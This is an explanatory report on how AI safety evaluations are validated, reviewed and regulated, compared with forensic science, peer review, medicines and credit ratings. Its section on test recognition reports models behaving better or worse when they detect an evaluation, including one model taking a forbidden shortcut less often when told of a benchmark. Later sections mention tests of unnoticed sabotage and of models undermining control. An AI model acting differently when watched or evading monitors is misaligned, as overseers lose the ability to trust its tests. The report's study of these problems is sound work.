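Both harnesses are acceptable. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter is closer to how customers use the models. When testing for a dangerous skill, evaluators should use the strongest set-up that a real user could plausibly assemble, since a weak harness can make a capable model look harmless.

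### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so an evaluator can follow the protocol correctly and still get a misleading result. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

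The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test may explain the result. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, while telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the results in opposite directions. The real situations matched the test only roughly, and the study covered only six models.

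OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. A developer could therefore still use the test to compare models, but not to estimate how often a model would ignore a warning after release.

Other models have behaved better when they recognised a test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, on the blog thezvi, quotes an example from the system card, the report Anthropic published with that model. When researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests, it became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse, so real users might get more harmful help than the tests suggested. But Anthropic also thought that wondering about a test might be one way the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder about a test when dealing with real criminals.

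*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a larger effect, from a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a behavioural benchmark. Its predecessor's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single artificial task, but it suggests that a finding about one model may not hold for the next.

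Developers now admit that good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the model recognises the test. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's view that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates of recognition "significant, and not always verbalized", so counting only the times a model mentions being tested will miss some cases. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* on thezvi, reports more signs of recognition than for GPT-6 Astra.

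A reader also needs to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for internal signs that the model was treating a situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little or no indication of whether this made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because nobody can correct for a bias without knowing its direction and size.

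The developer's 520 blunt requests for help with crime are very unlike ordinary use. More realistic tests may help. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, found that models suspected a test about as often in its simulations of ordinary use as in real use, which was not true of traditional evaluations. But a model may still notice inconsistencies in simulated replies from software tools, and a scenario that fools one generation of models may not fool the next.

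### Proficiency tests for evaluators

Forensic laboratories test their examiners as well as their methods. In an ordinary proficiency test, an outside provider prepares samples with known answers, sends them to many laboratories and marks their reports. The examiners know they are being tested, so they may take more care than usual.

In a blind test, a quality manager makes up a case, gives it normal paperwork and submits it through the same channel as police evidence. The examiner works on it without knowing it is a test. The test also checks the rest of the laboratory's work, such as whether staff label the samples correctly and whether the final report matches the examiner's notes. PCAST wanted blind testing to become common in large laboratories. But it takes considerable effort, and examiners may notice an odd package or a missing form, as some did with the mock cases in Houston.

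A few tests a year can expose a badly trained examiner, but they can't measure a low error rate. An examiner who gets ten out of ten could still have a true error rate of up to about 26%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

AI evaluators could run blind tests more cheaply. A manager could mix replies already known to give usable help into those a grader reads, making sure they look like the tested model's other replies. If the grader flags all 20 planted replies, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the share the grader misses is about 14%. If the grader flags all 60 of 60, it is about 5%. Evaluators can test a language model used as a grader in the same way, and should repeat the test whenever the developer updates that model.

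The manager could give a red team a model with a planted weakness under an ordinary version name. This takes more time, because the team may spend days attacking a model nobody plans to release.

### The record of the 520 requests

Kalkar and colleagues want the record of an evaluation to specify the version and components of the system, its permitted and excluded uses, the outside tools that affect it, and anything the evaluators did not examine. For the developer's test, an outside reviewer would need:

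- the exact version of the model, the date of the test, and every difference between the tested system and the released one;
- the standing instructions, content filter, tools and settings, and how many answers the team took for each request;
- all 520 requests, and the date when the team fixed the list;
- the scoring script, with its rules for empty, garbled and vague replies;
- every raw reply in the order it arrived, including replies from repeated runs;
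- each grader's verdicts before any discussion, the counts of agreement, and the grader's results on planted replies;
- every departure from the protocol, with the reason and the name of the person who approved it;
- any signs that the model recognised the test;
- what the test left out, such as long conversations and other languages.

Some of the raw replies may be dangerous to publish, but the developer can still show them to a reviewer in confidence.

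Suppose the record shows that the connection dropped for an hour and 60 of the 520 replies came back empty. Removing them raises the upper bound on the harm rate only from 0.57% to 0.65%. But if the team sent the requests in order of topic, those 60 might be all the requests about poisons. The developer would then have no evidence about how its model responds to such requests, and the reviewer could discover this only from the raw replies.

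## How much peer review and general acceptance count

A peer reviewer for a journal or conference would probably never see those raw replies. Reviewers normally read the manuscript, which contains the argument, a description of the test, a few example items and the reported results. Some also receive code or data, but they seldom rerun the test or check the answer key. They might notice that 520 one-line requests leave out long conversations, or that the conclusion goes further than the results. They would not notice that a script had counted empty replies as refusals unless the manuscript mentioned it.

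Journals also differ in what a review involves. *Admitting Science* (O'Donohue and Gupta, 2025), a critique of the American rules on expert evidence, points out that some journals use one reviewer and others five or more. Nobody has settled whether reviewers should only read the paper critically or also examine the raw data and repeat the analyses.

O'Donohue and Gupta cite several studies of how well peer review works, mostly from psychology. In one, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci (1982) took 12 published articles by well-known researchers, substituted obscure authors and institutions, and resubmitted them to the journals that had printed them. Editors recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine, citing poor methods. O'Donohue and Gupta see this as evidence of bias towards prestige. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles under famous names for comparison, so the rejections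 could also mean that reviewers disagree so much that a second verdict is partly luck. Either way, acceptance by those journals was weaker evidence of sound methods than a reader would assume.

Marjan Bakker and Jelte Wicherts (2011) recalculated the statistics in 281 psychology articles and found that about 15% contained at least one incorrect statistical conclusion. Reviewers could have caught many of these by redoing the calculations. Fabricated data are harder to detect from a manuscript, and the psychologist Diederik Stapel got at least 14 papers based on them through peer review.

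### What reviewers let through in 445 benchmarks

The review by Bean and colleagues gives some idea of what peer reviewers accept in AI research. It began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model discarded those clearly off the subject, leaving 522. Then 29 experts read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, they recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, how its items were chosen and scored, and what its authors concluded.

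| What the authors did | Share of 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measured this | 53.4% |
| Compared the models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Chose all items by convenience sampling | 12.3% |
| Chose some items by convenience sampling | a further 27.0% |

Convenience sampling means taking items from whatever dataset is easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers. About 39% of the articles used convenience sampling at least in part, although the review's recommendations mention only the 27% figure.

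The most telling finding is that 84% of the articles were published without any uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Reviewers could see this omission in the manuscript and ask for the missing statistics without needing the data or code. Suppose a paper reports that one model scored 82% on 200 questions and another scored 79%. Each score has a margin of error of more than five percentage points, so the order could easily reverse on another 200 questions.

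Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define precisely what the benchmark measures and what it leaves out.
2. Measure only that. If a strict answer format defeats some models, for example, test the format separately.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. When reusing old questions, explain their weaknesses and compare the new results with the old ones.
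5. Prepare for models that have seen the questions in training, for instance by keeping some items private.
6. Report the sample size and uncertainty, and use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the models' mistakes to see whether they failed for the reason the benchmark assumes.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure.

They apply these to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics but less valid as a test of logical reasoning. They also think models' exposure to the questions has probably raised scores over time.

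The eight recommendations are good, but none includes a positive control, so the developer with the 520 refusals could follow them all and still not know its false negative rate.

The review also cannot show that any particular benchmark is bad. The experts recorded what each article reported, and an article without a statistical test may still be right, especially if one model beat another by 40 points. Most articles had only one main reader. For 46 articles that two people assessed, chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52, so a second expert might well dispute some entries for any one benchmark. The experts did not examine rejected papers, which may have been worse, so the review shows that peer review lets many weaknesses through but not how many it stops. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which developers may use in safety decisions.

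### Whose acceptance counts

O'Donohue and Gupta object that nobody has defined general acceptance, which is the *Frye* standard and one of the *Daubert* factors. For a chemical test, the relevant community could be all chemists, those who have published on the test, or those who use it at work. Judges rarely have a survey of any of these groups, and the rule sets no required share, such as 51%. "Acceptance" is also vague, since a chemist who accepts a test might consider it promising, adequately proven or merely better than its rivals.

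General acceptance is weakest as evidence when the community consists of the method's users, as it did when judges asked forensic dentists about bite marks. Many people run an AI benchmark to compare their scores with published ones, so a thousand papers that report a score may show only that the benchmark is convenient. In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban treated peer-reviewed methods or detailed reporting as grounds for more confidence in a study, but did not count citations as evidence of quality. Acceptance was also only weakly related to technical quality among psychological tests used in court.

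O'Donohue and Gupta also criticise *Daubert* factor by factor. The Supreme Court asked whether a theory or technique can be and has been tested. They object that this confuses being testable with having been tested, and leaves out the results of the tests. They add that most scientific theories have no known error rate. When they searched a large psychology database for "potential error rate", they found 58 peer-reviewed articles, none of which gave such a rate for a theory or technique. This objection is stronger for theories than for evaluation methods. Nobody can state the error rate of the theory of evolution, but researchers can measure how often a fingerprint examiner or a test of AI models gets the wrong answer.

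Their main example is child sexual abuse accommodation syndrome, a set of five reactions, including delayed reporting, that the psychiatrist Roland Summit attributed to abused children in 1983. Under *Frye*, courts in California, New York and Illinois admitted expert testimony about the syndrome, while courts in Pennsylvania and Florida excluded it. O'Donohue and Gupta report a similar split under *Daubert*, but their only example of an exclusion is New Jersey, where the court applied *Frye*, as they explain elsewhere in the article.

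Some of the disagreement is also about what the testimony was for. California's courts allow it to explain why an abused child might delay telling anyone, but not to prove that the abuse happened. New Jersey's highest court found that scientists agreed on delayed disclosure but not on the other four reactions. A judge who asks only whether "the syndrome" is accepted will miss this difference.

O'Donohue and Gupta would replace both standards with 39 criteria, including the quality of the testing, replication, conflicts of interest and whether a better theory exists. No single criterion is necessary or sufficient, so a judge would have to weigh them with help from experts on both sides. Even apparently objective criteria, such as the error rate, need care. They quote a 97% error rate for the syndrome, calculated by multiplying assumed frequencies of the five reactions. If the frequencies were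 right and the reactions independent, 97% of abused children would lack at least one reaction. That would be a false negative rate only if an expert required all five, and it doesn't measure false positives.

The best defence of general acceptance is that judges are poorly equipped to assess scientific validity. Zach Alter (2017), whom O'Donohue and Gupta cite, explains that Minnesota's version of the *Frye* rule lets judges defer to scientists instead of becoming amateur scientists. Evidence suggests that many judges need this help. Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) found that some were willing to admit psychological studies with no control group or a biased experimenter. Applying a list of 39 criteria would be even harder for them.

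The defence works if the scientists have examined the evidence and would lose nothing by rejecting the method. Developers can find such scientists more easily than judges can, because judges must wait for lawyers to call witnesses. The developer could ask fraud investigators, measurement specialists and safety researchers at other organisations whether refusals of the 520 single requests predict what a persistent criminal could get from the model.

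### Stronger forms of review

Outsiders can learn more about a study if they see its plan before the test or have more than the manuscript. O'Donohue and Gupta's criteria include three ways to do this: registering a study's methods publicly in advance, publishing the raw data, and having independent laboratories repeat the work. Reviewers can also do an artifact check, in which they run the study's code and inspect its files.

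| Form of review | What it could catch in the developer's test | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registered protocol | A scoring rule that changed after the results came in | A bad plan that the team followed exactly |
| Artifact check | Empty replies that the script counted as refusals | Requests unlike those criminals send |
| Repetition with the same requests | A lucky run or a fault in the first team's set-up | Any weakness in the list itself |
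| Repetition with new requests | A list that was too easy or that the model had memorised | A mistaken idea of misuse that both teams share |

The last of these would help the developer most, since the main doubts are about the list. Another team could write 520 new requests with fairly little effort, preferably without seeing the originals. An artifact check would be quicker and should come first, because there is little point in repeating a test whose script does not work.

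### Outside review of a developer's risk report

In a risk report, a developer combines test results with other evidence to argue that a model is acceptably safe. Outside reviewers can examine the whole argument, including material the developer does not publish.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows what such access can reveal. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

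METR saw the survey questions, summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report, and some results from the company's monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up. The lowest answer on the survey was "unlikely", meaning a probability below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the probability was 40%, they would have chosen the most reassuring answer. The survey's wording also suggested that Anthropic did not expect the model to have the relevant abilities.

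When asked whether the model met the threshold, five employees initially gave an answer other than no. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that none of the participants believed it did. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. A peer reviewer with only the published report could not have known this.

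METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating research. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to state that the survey had assumed only "modest" improvements. Those corrections would make the report more accurate but would not make the survey much stronger evidence. The review began in March, after the model's release, so it could not have affected the release decision.

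When reviewers have private access, readers cannot check everything the reviewers relied on. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), an earlier review of a different report on Opus 4.6, METR dropped or softened some objections after Anthropic answered its questions privately. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in a test of whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and METR learned that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more likely to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

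Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review of the research claims. It did not use the veto or redact anything, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if the review never appeared. In future, METR wants developers to be able to redact reviews but not veto them. Such reviews remain largely voluntary. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the company's August 2026 report but had not done so.

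Reviewers can have more influence if they examine a method before the model is released. METR (2025) did this for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI had run experiments to see whether a malicious user could retrain it to be dangerous. METR reviewed these experiments within a narrow scope set by OpenAI and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had to approve METR's public account, but OpenAI's model card lists both the recommendations it adopted and those it did not, so readers can judge whether the company ignored anything important.

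### If the 520 refusals had passed peer review

Suppose a leading conference had published the developer's test. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how often reviewers accept unsound methods. If they accepted 60% of papers with sound methods and 40% of those with unsound ones, publication would multiply the odds that a method is sound by 1.5, raising a 50% probability to 60%. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for evaluation papers, but Bean and colleagues' findings make it hard to believe that reviewers are much better than this at telling sound methods from unsound ones.

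Peer review may help a developer choose which methods to examine first, but it should not settle whether to rely on one. General acceptance deserves similar weight if independent specialists have examined the method for the same purpose, but very little if the only evidence is that many companies use it. A successful replication with new requests deserves considerably more weight, though it cannot replace a test on models known to be dangerous. The weight of an outside review depends on what the reviewers saw, so a decision-maker should check their access before reading their conclusion.

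In the fraud case, publication would help the developer's expert with one Daubert factor, but it would not lower the 0.57% upper bound on the harm rate or show how many dangerous models the list misses. By the time the paper appeared, the developer might be selling a newer model that the reviewers had never read about.

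## Who approves methods before safety decisions rely on them

Courts examine a method only after somebody sues or prosecutes, and journals only after somebody submits a paper. Regulators of medicines and nuclear reactors expect a company to show that a method works before the company relies on the results.

### Medicines, reactors and laboratories

Drug manufacturers use analytical procedures to measure properties such as the amount of active ingredient in a tablet. Kalkar and colleagues cite 2024 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that calls for data showing that each procedure suits its intended purpose. For example, a manufacturer might run a positive control to check that the procedure correctly measures a known amount of the drug, and a negative control to check that it detects none in samples without the drug. The 520 requests lack both kinds of control.

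FDA reviewers consider the data when the company applies to sell the medicine. They can accept the procedure and still reject the medicine, since an accurate measurement may show that the tablets are too weak. The guidance isn't binding, so a company may validate its procedure another way, but the FDA can reject the application if it doesn't trust the measurements.

Nuclear regulators have a harder problem, because nobody can deliberately cause a serious accident in a working reactor. Engineers use computer models to predict how one would unfold. Guidance issued by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2005 covers how to validate these models, including by comparing their predictions with experimental data. The experiments often use a small replica of part of a reactor, so the applicant must also explain why the results would hold at full size. AI evaluators who use planted faults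 or simulated users must similarly explain why their results would hold for real faults or users.

Testing laboratories often follow an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. An accreditation body sends assessors to check a laboratory's records and watch its staff work, and accredits it only for particular tests. A laboratory that uses an established method must show that it can perform the method properly. If it invents a method or changes an established one, it must also validate the method.

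| Field | Who supplies the evidence | Who judges it | What happens without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The manufacturer | FDA reviewers | The FDA can refuse the application to sell the medicine. |
| Reactor accident models | The reactor's designer or operator | NRC staff | The company cannot use the model's predictions to support its licence. |
| Testing laboratories | The laboratory | An accreditation body | The laboratory can often still run the test, but customers and regulators may reject the results. |

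Under the laboratory rule, a team that used someone else's validated benchmark would only have to show that it ran the benchmark correctly. The developer wrote its own 520 requests, so it would have to validate them.

AI evaluators cannot simply copy these systems, because a model known to be dangerous is much harder to prepare than a sample with a known amount of a drug. A regulator that demanded equally good evidence might be unable to approve any AI safety test.

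### What AI rules ask of the method

The Illinois law SB 315 mostly requires developers to test their models, without requiring anyone to show that the tests work. It covers developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as expert-level help with a chemical weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The framework must give the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities.

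The developer must hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of advanced models and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Levi and colleagues say it covers compliance with the whole act and the developer's internal controls, while DLA Piper (2026) says it covers compliance with the section on frameworks. In both accounts, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied.

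Suppose our developer were large enough to fall under this law, and its framework treated a model as unable to help with chemical weapons if the model refused every request about the listed poisons. An auditor could confirm that the developer ran the test, recorded the refusals and followed its framework. The auditor's report must include recommendations wherever the developer has deviated from the law, and a good auditor might use these to suggest a better test. But following a framework built on a poor test might not count as a deviation.

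The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Levi and colleagues list violations such as failing to commission an audit, publish a required document or report a serious incident. Their examples do not include using a test that misses most dangerous models.

California's SB 813 addresses methods a little more directly. Under its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), organizations applying to become verification organizations must list the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies they propose to use. The state's Government Operations Agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the methods behind its assessment. Designated organizations must summarise their methods in an annual report. None of these provisions expressly requires an error rate or any other evidence that the methods work.

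The agency could add such a requirement itself. It has until 1 January 2028 to write the detailed criteria, and the law sets only a minimum list of things to consider. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers would know a good deal about the weaknesses of current tests, though their employers might prefer criteria the companies already meet.

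An audit has limited legal effect under SB 813. If somebody sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarizes an earlier version that would have required courts to presume a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved organization had certified its model, unless the injured person proved otherwise. A weak certification test could then have made it harder for victims to win. Dropping the presumption made the lack of a validity requirement less harmful.

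The EU AI Act contains more on what measurements mean. Mukundan and colleagues point to Article 10, which covers the data behind high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers will have to address their assumptions about what the data measure and represent, such as that staying in a job shows diligence. Other articles concern testing, accuracy and the information given to users. But these articles do not apply to a general-purpose chatbot merely because it has dangerous capabilities. Its developer has separate duties under the Act, and the code of practice explains how to meet them.

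In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework includes a provision, MEASURE 2.5, under which organisations should demonstrate before deployment that an AI system is valid and consistent. Mukundan and colleagues note that the accompanying playbook separates construct validity from internal and external validity. Internal validity concerns whether the evidence supports the claimed relationship, and external validity concerns whether that evidence applies to the people and setting where the system will be used.

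The playbook also warns about using proxies for properties like honesty, and recommends that organisations write down their assumptions and consult specialists. This is good advice for the developer with the 520 refusals, who relies on a proxy for safety. But the playbook is voluntary, and its requirement concerns the AI system. Hiring software is itself the measuring instrument, so validating the system also validates the instrument. With a chatbot, the instrument is the benchmark, and the developer would have to apply the same questions to it separately.

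Two American bills would give methods more attention. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Ohio bill that would license verification organizations only if their methods were rigorous enough for the risks they assess. The state could revoke a licence if the methods became obsolete. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months. It would also ask NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop evaluation standards. Neither bill had become law by October 2026.

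Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill under which, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. A test with a high false negative rate would then leave the government without a warning or grounds to act. A validity requirement therefore matters more in such a law than in one that only asks developers to publish their results.

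### Making validity a condition of designation

In a November 2026 paper on verification organizations, Kalkar and colleagues make the fullest proposal for approving AI evaluation methods. They argue that a method's credibility should rest on evidence of what it can assess, under which conditions and with what limits, and that wide use and professional approval are not enough. An organization seeking official designation would have to justify its methods and show that its staff are competent.

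They divide the work among several bodies:

1. A standards-setting body defines the minimum requirements for an evaluation, including how to report uncertainty.
2. Validation institutions, such as university laboratories or NIST, run validation studies and share their test materials and results.
3. The verification organization explains why its chosen method suits the question it has been asked.
4. A designation body decides whether the explanation is good enough, partly by inspecting the organization's work.

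Separating these jobs would reduce the problem of practitioners judging their own method, which was a major reason bite-mark comparison stayed in court. An organization that had spent a year building a benchmark would not be the only one deciding whether it worked. Sharing studies would also save money, because 20 organizations could rely on one good study instead of each running a small one.

Designation would cover only certain kinds of work. An organization approved to evaluate AI tutors in schools would not automatically be approved to test whether a model can attack computer networks. Before each evaluation, the organization would write down its question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needed. It would later explain any changes. The designation body would review a mix of randomly selected cases, high-stakes cases and those that had prompted complaints. If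 a conclusion lacked support, the organization would have to repeat the analysis or run more tests at its own expense.

Verification organizations would also have to disclose when no validated or sufficiently reliable method exists for a question. Evaluators might report that nobody has validated a test for how often the developer's chatbot helps persistent users with poisoning, and then describe what they tried. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a proper finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information. Disclosing the gap would be better than leaving the question out of the report, but it wouldn't stop the developer from releasing the model.

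The main weakness of the proposal is that most of the institutions do not exist yet, or have no mandate to do this work. The proposal therefore calls for designating organizations in stages. At first, the designation body would check what it can already verify, such as technical expertise and quality management, and it would require validated methods as they became available. During the first stage, an organization could be officially designated while using unvalidated tests, and customers might not know this. Each public report should therefore state the organization's stage of designation and what the designation body has not checked.

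The paper also comes from people with a stake in the subject. They belong to organisations that work on independent AI evaluation, and two of them run a project that supplies methods for testing AI in real-world conditions. They want verification to cover everyday uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks, which would create more work for evaluators like themselves. This doesn't weaken the case for separate validation, but a designation body should scrutinise their methods as closely as anyone else's.

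### The credit-rating precedent

An independent evaluator may still be reluctant to disappoint the company that pays it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to judge how risky their securities were. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors who relied on the ratings lost money when the housing market collapsed. The US government's official designation of these agencies did not prevent the failure.

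Shopping around for evaluators can make a dangerous model much more likely to get a clean report. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing the danger and issuing a clean report. If the developer hires five evaluators whose mistakes are independent and publishes only the best report, the chance that at least one report is clean rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, even if all five evaluators are honest. A public register that lists every evaluation before it begins would expose this practice.

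Under SB 813, an evaluator may accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This condition bars direct payment for a favorable result, but a developer can still give its next contract to the evaluator that was most lenient in the past.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay into a compulsory fund. A separate administrator would collect the money, choose an evaluator and pay it for completing agreed stages of the work. The company could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or the wrong qualifications, but could not pick one itself. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults, and could not sell the company advice on fixing the problems they found. Part of the fund would pay for repeating evaluations, and another part for developing and sharing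 methods.

The proposal draws on several existing arrangements, but the closest ones are precedents for only parts of it. Public companies pay fees to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors. The companies still choose and pay the auditors themselves, so this is a precedent only for funding an overseer. Drug companies pay fees towards the FDA's review of their products, but the FDA is a public agency and makes the decision itself. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a better model for assigning evaluators, since it can appoint an expert to review a firm and make the firm pay.

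Running a compulsory fund would take time as well as money. Someone would have to write tenders, compare bids and settle disputes, while leading AI companies release new models about every two months on average. The administrator could reduce the delay by appointing evaluators for a year at a time. Even if the fund assigned evaluators fairly and kept them independent, it could still pay them all to use the same weak benchmark.

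### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. The companies have since carried out these promises in different ways.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a large consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that the two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

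In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers the same access as its own staff. They received company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's risk teams use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees may share information with them freely, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

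These terms are much better than those for METR's earlier review, when Anthropic had a veto. But Anthropic has three levels of access, and METR is the only evaluator at this one. At the lowest level, organisations such as the biosecurity group SecureBio still need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic also says evaluators need to be able to notice when an evaluation fails, so its embedded evaluators should at least be able to look for faults in the methods.

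OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes four questions, including whether OpenAI's evaluations can get a model to undermine the systems that control it and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

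Transluce, a research organisation that develops tools for understanding AI models, has the assignment closest to screening a method. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to earn rewards by cheating. If Transluce finds a model that deceives people but passes the tests, OpenAI will learn that its tests can miss deception, which more passing results would not have shown. However, the pilot lasts only six weeks. Transluce describes its role as giving independent insights to OpenAI and the public, so OpenAI could keep using a test that Transluce had criticised.

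thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. The pilots are short, the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, and there are limits on whom they can talk to. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

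Apollo Research also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. A reasonable argument for this rule is that an employee may be mistaken. But the most useful information about a test may come from the person who knows why the team dropped the difficult questions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo Research can at least tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

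Employees may also be afraid to speak to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, says that two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

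Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some findings. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作* cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and adds that Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. These ties would make Goodfire a poor choice to approve either company's methods, even though its technical work may be excellent.

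Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding evaluators makes it normal for developers to set the terms. They are right to worry, because both companies chose their evaluators and decided how much each could see. Still, METR found the missing answer in Anthropic's employee survey only because it had inside access. The best arrangement would give the access METR now has at Anthropic to an evaluator the company did not choose.

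### Whether to wait for validated methods

People who agree that AI tests need validation can still disagree about when to require it. The case for requiring it now is that weak tests are hard to remove once many people depend on them. A developer that puts a benchmark in its safety framework will want to keep using it to compare new models with old ones. Its auditor will check the framework, competitors may copy it, and regulators may start to regard it as normal practice. Something similar happened in courts with bite-mark evidence, where each ruling that admitted it made the next one easier.

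Kalkar and colleagues add a commercial reason to require validation, which is that it would protect careful firms. Evaluation could become a lucrative business in which firms sell quick checklists, and a firm that spent six months validating its test would struggle to compete with one that spent a weekend on it.

The case against a strict requirement is that the science is too young. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, describes outside assessment as relatively new, with methods that are still changing and few organisations able to do it rigorously. Its members have an interest in avoiding strict rules, but Kalkar and colleagues, who want more oversight, describe the field in much the same way.

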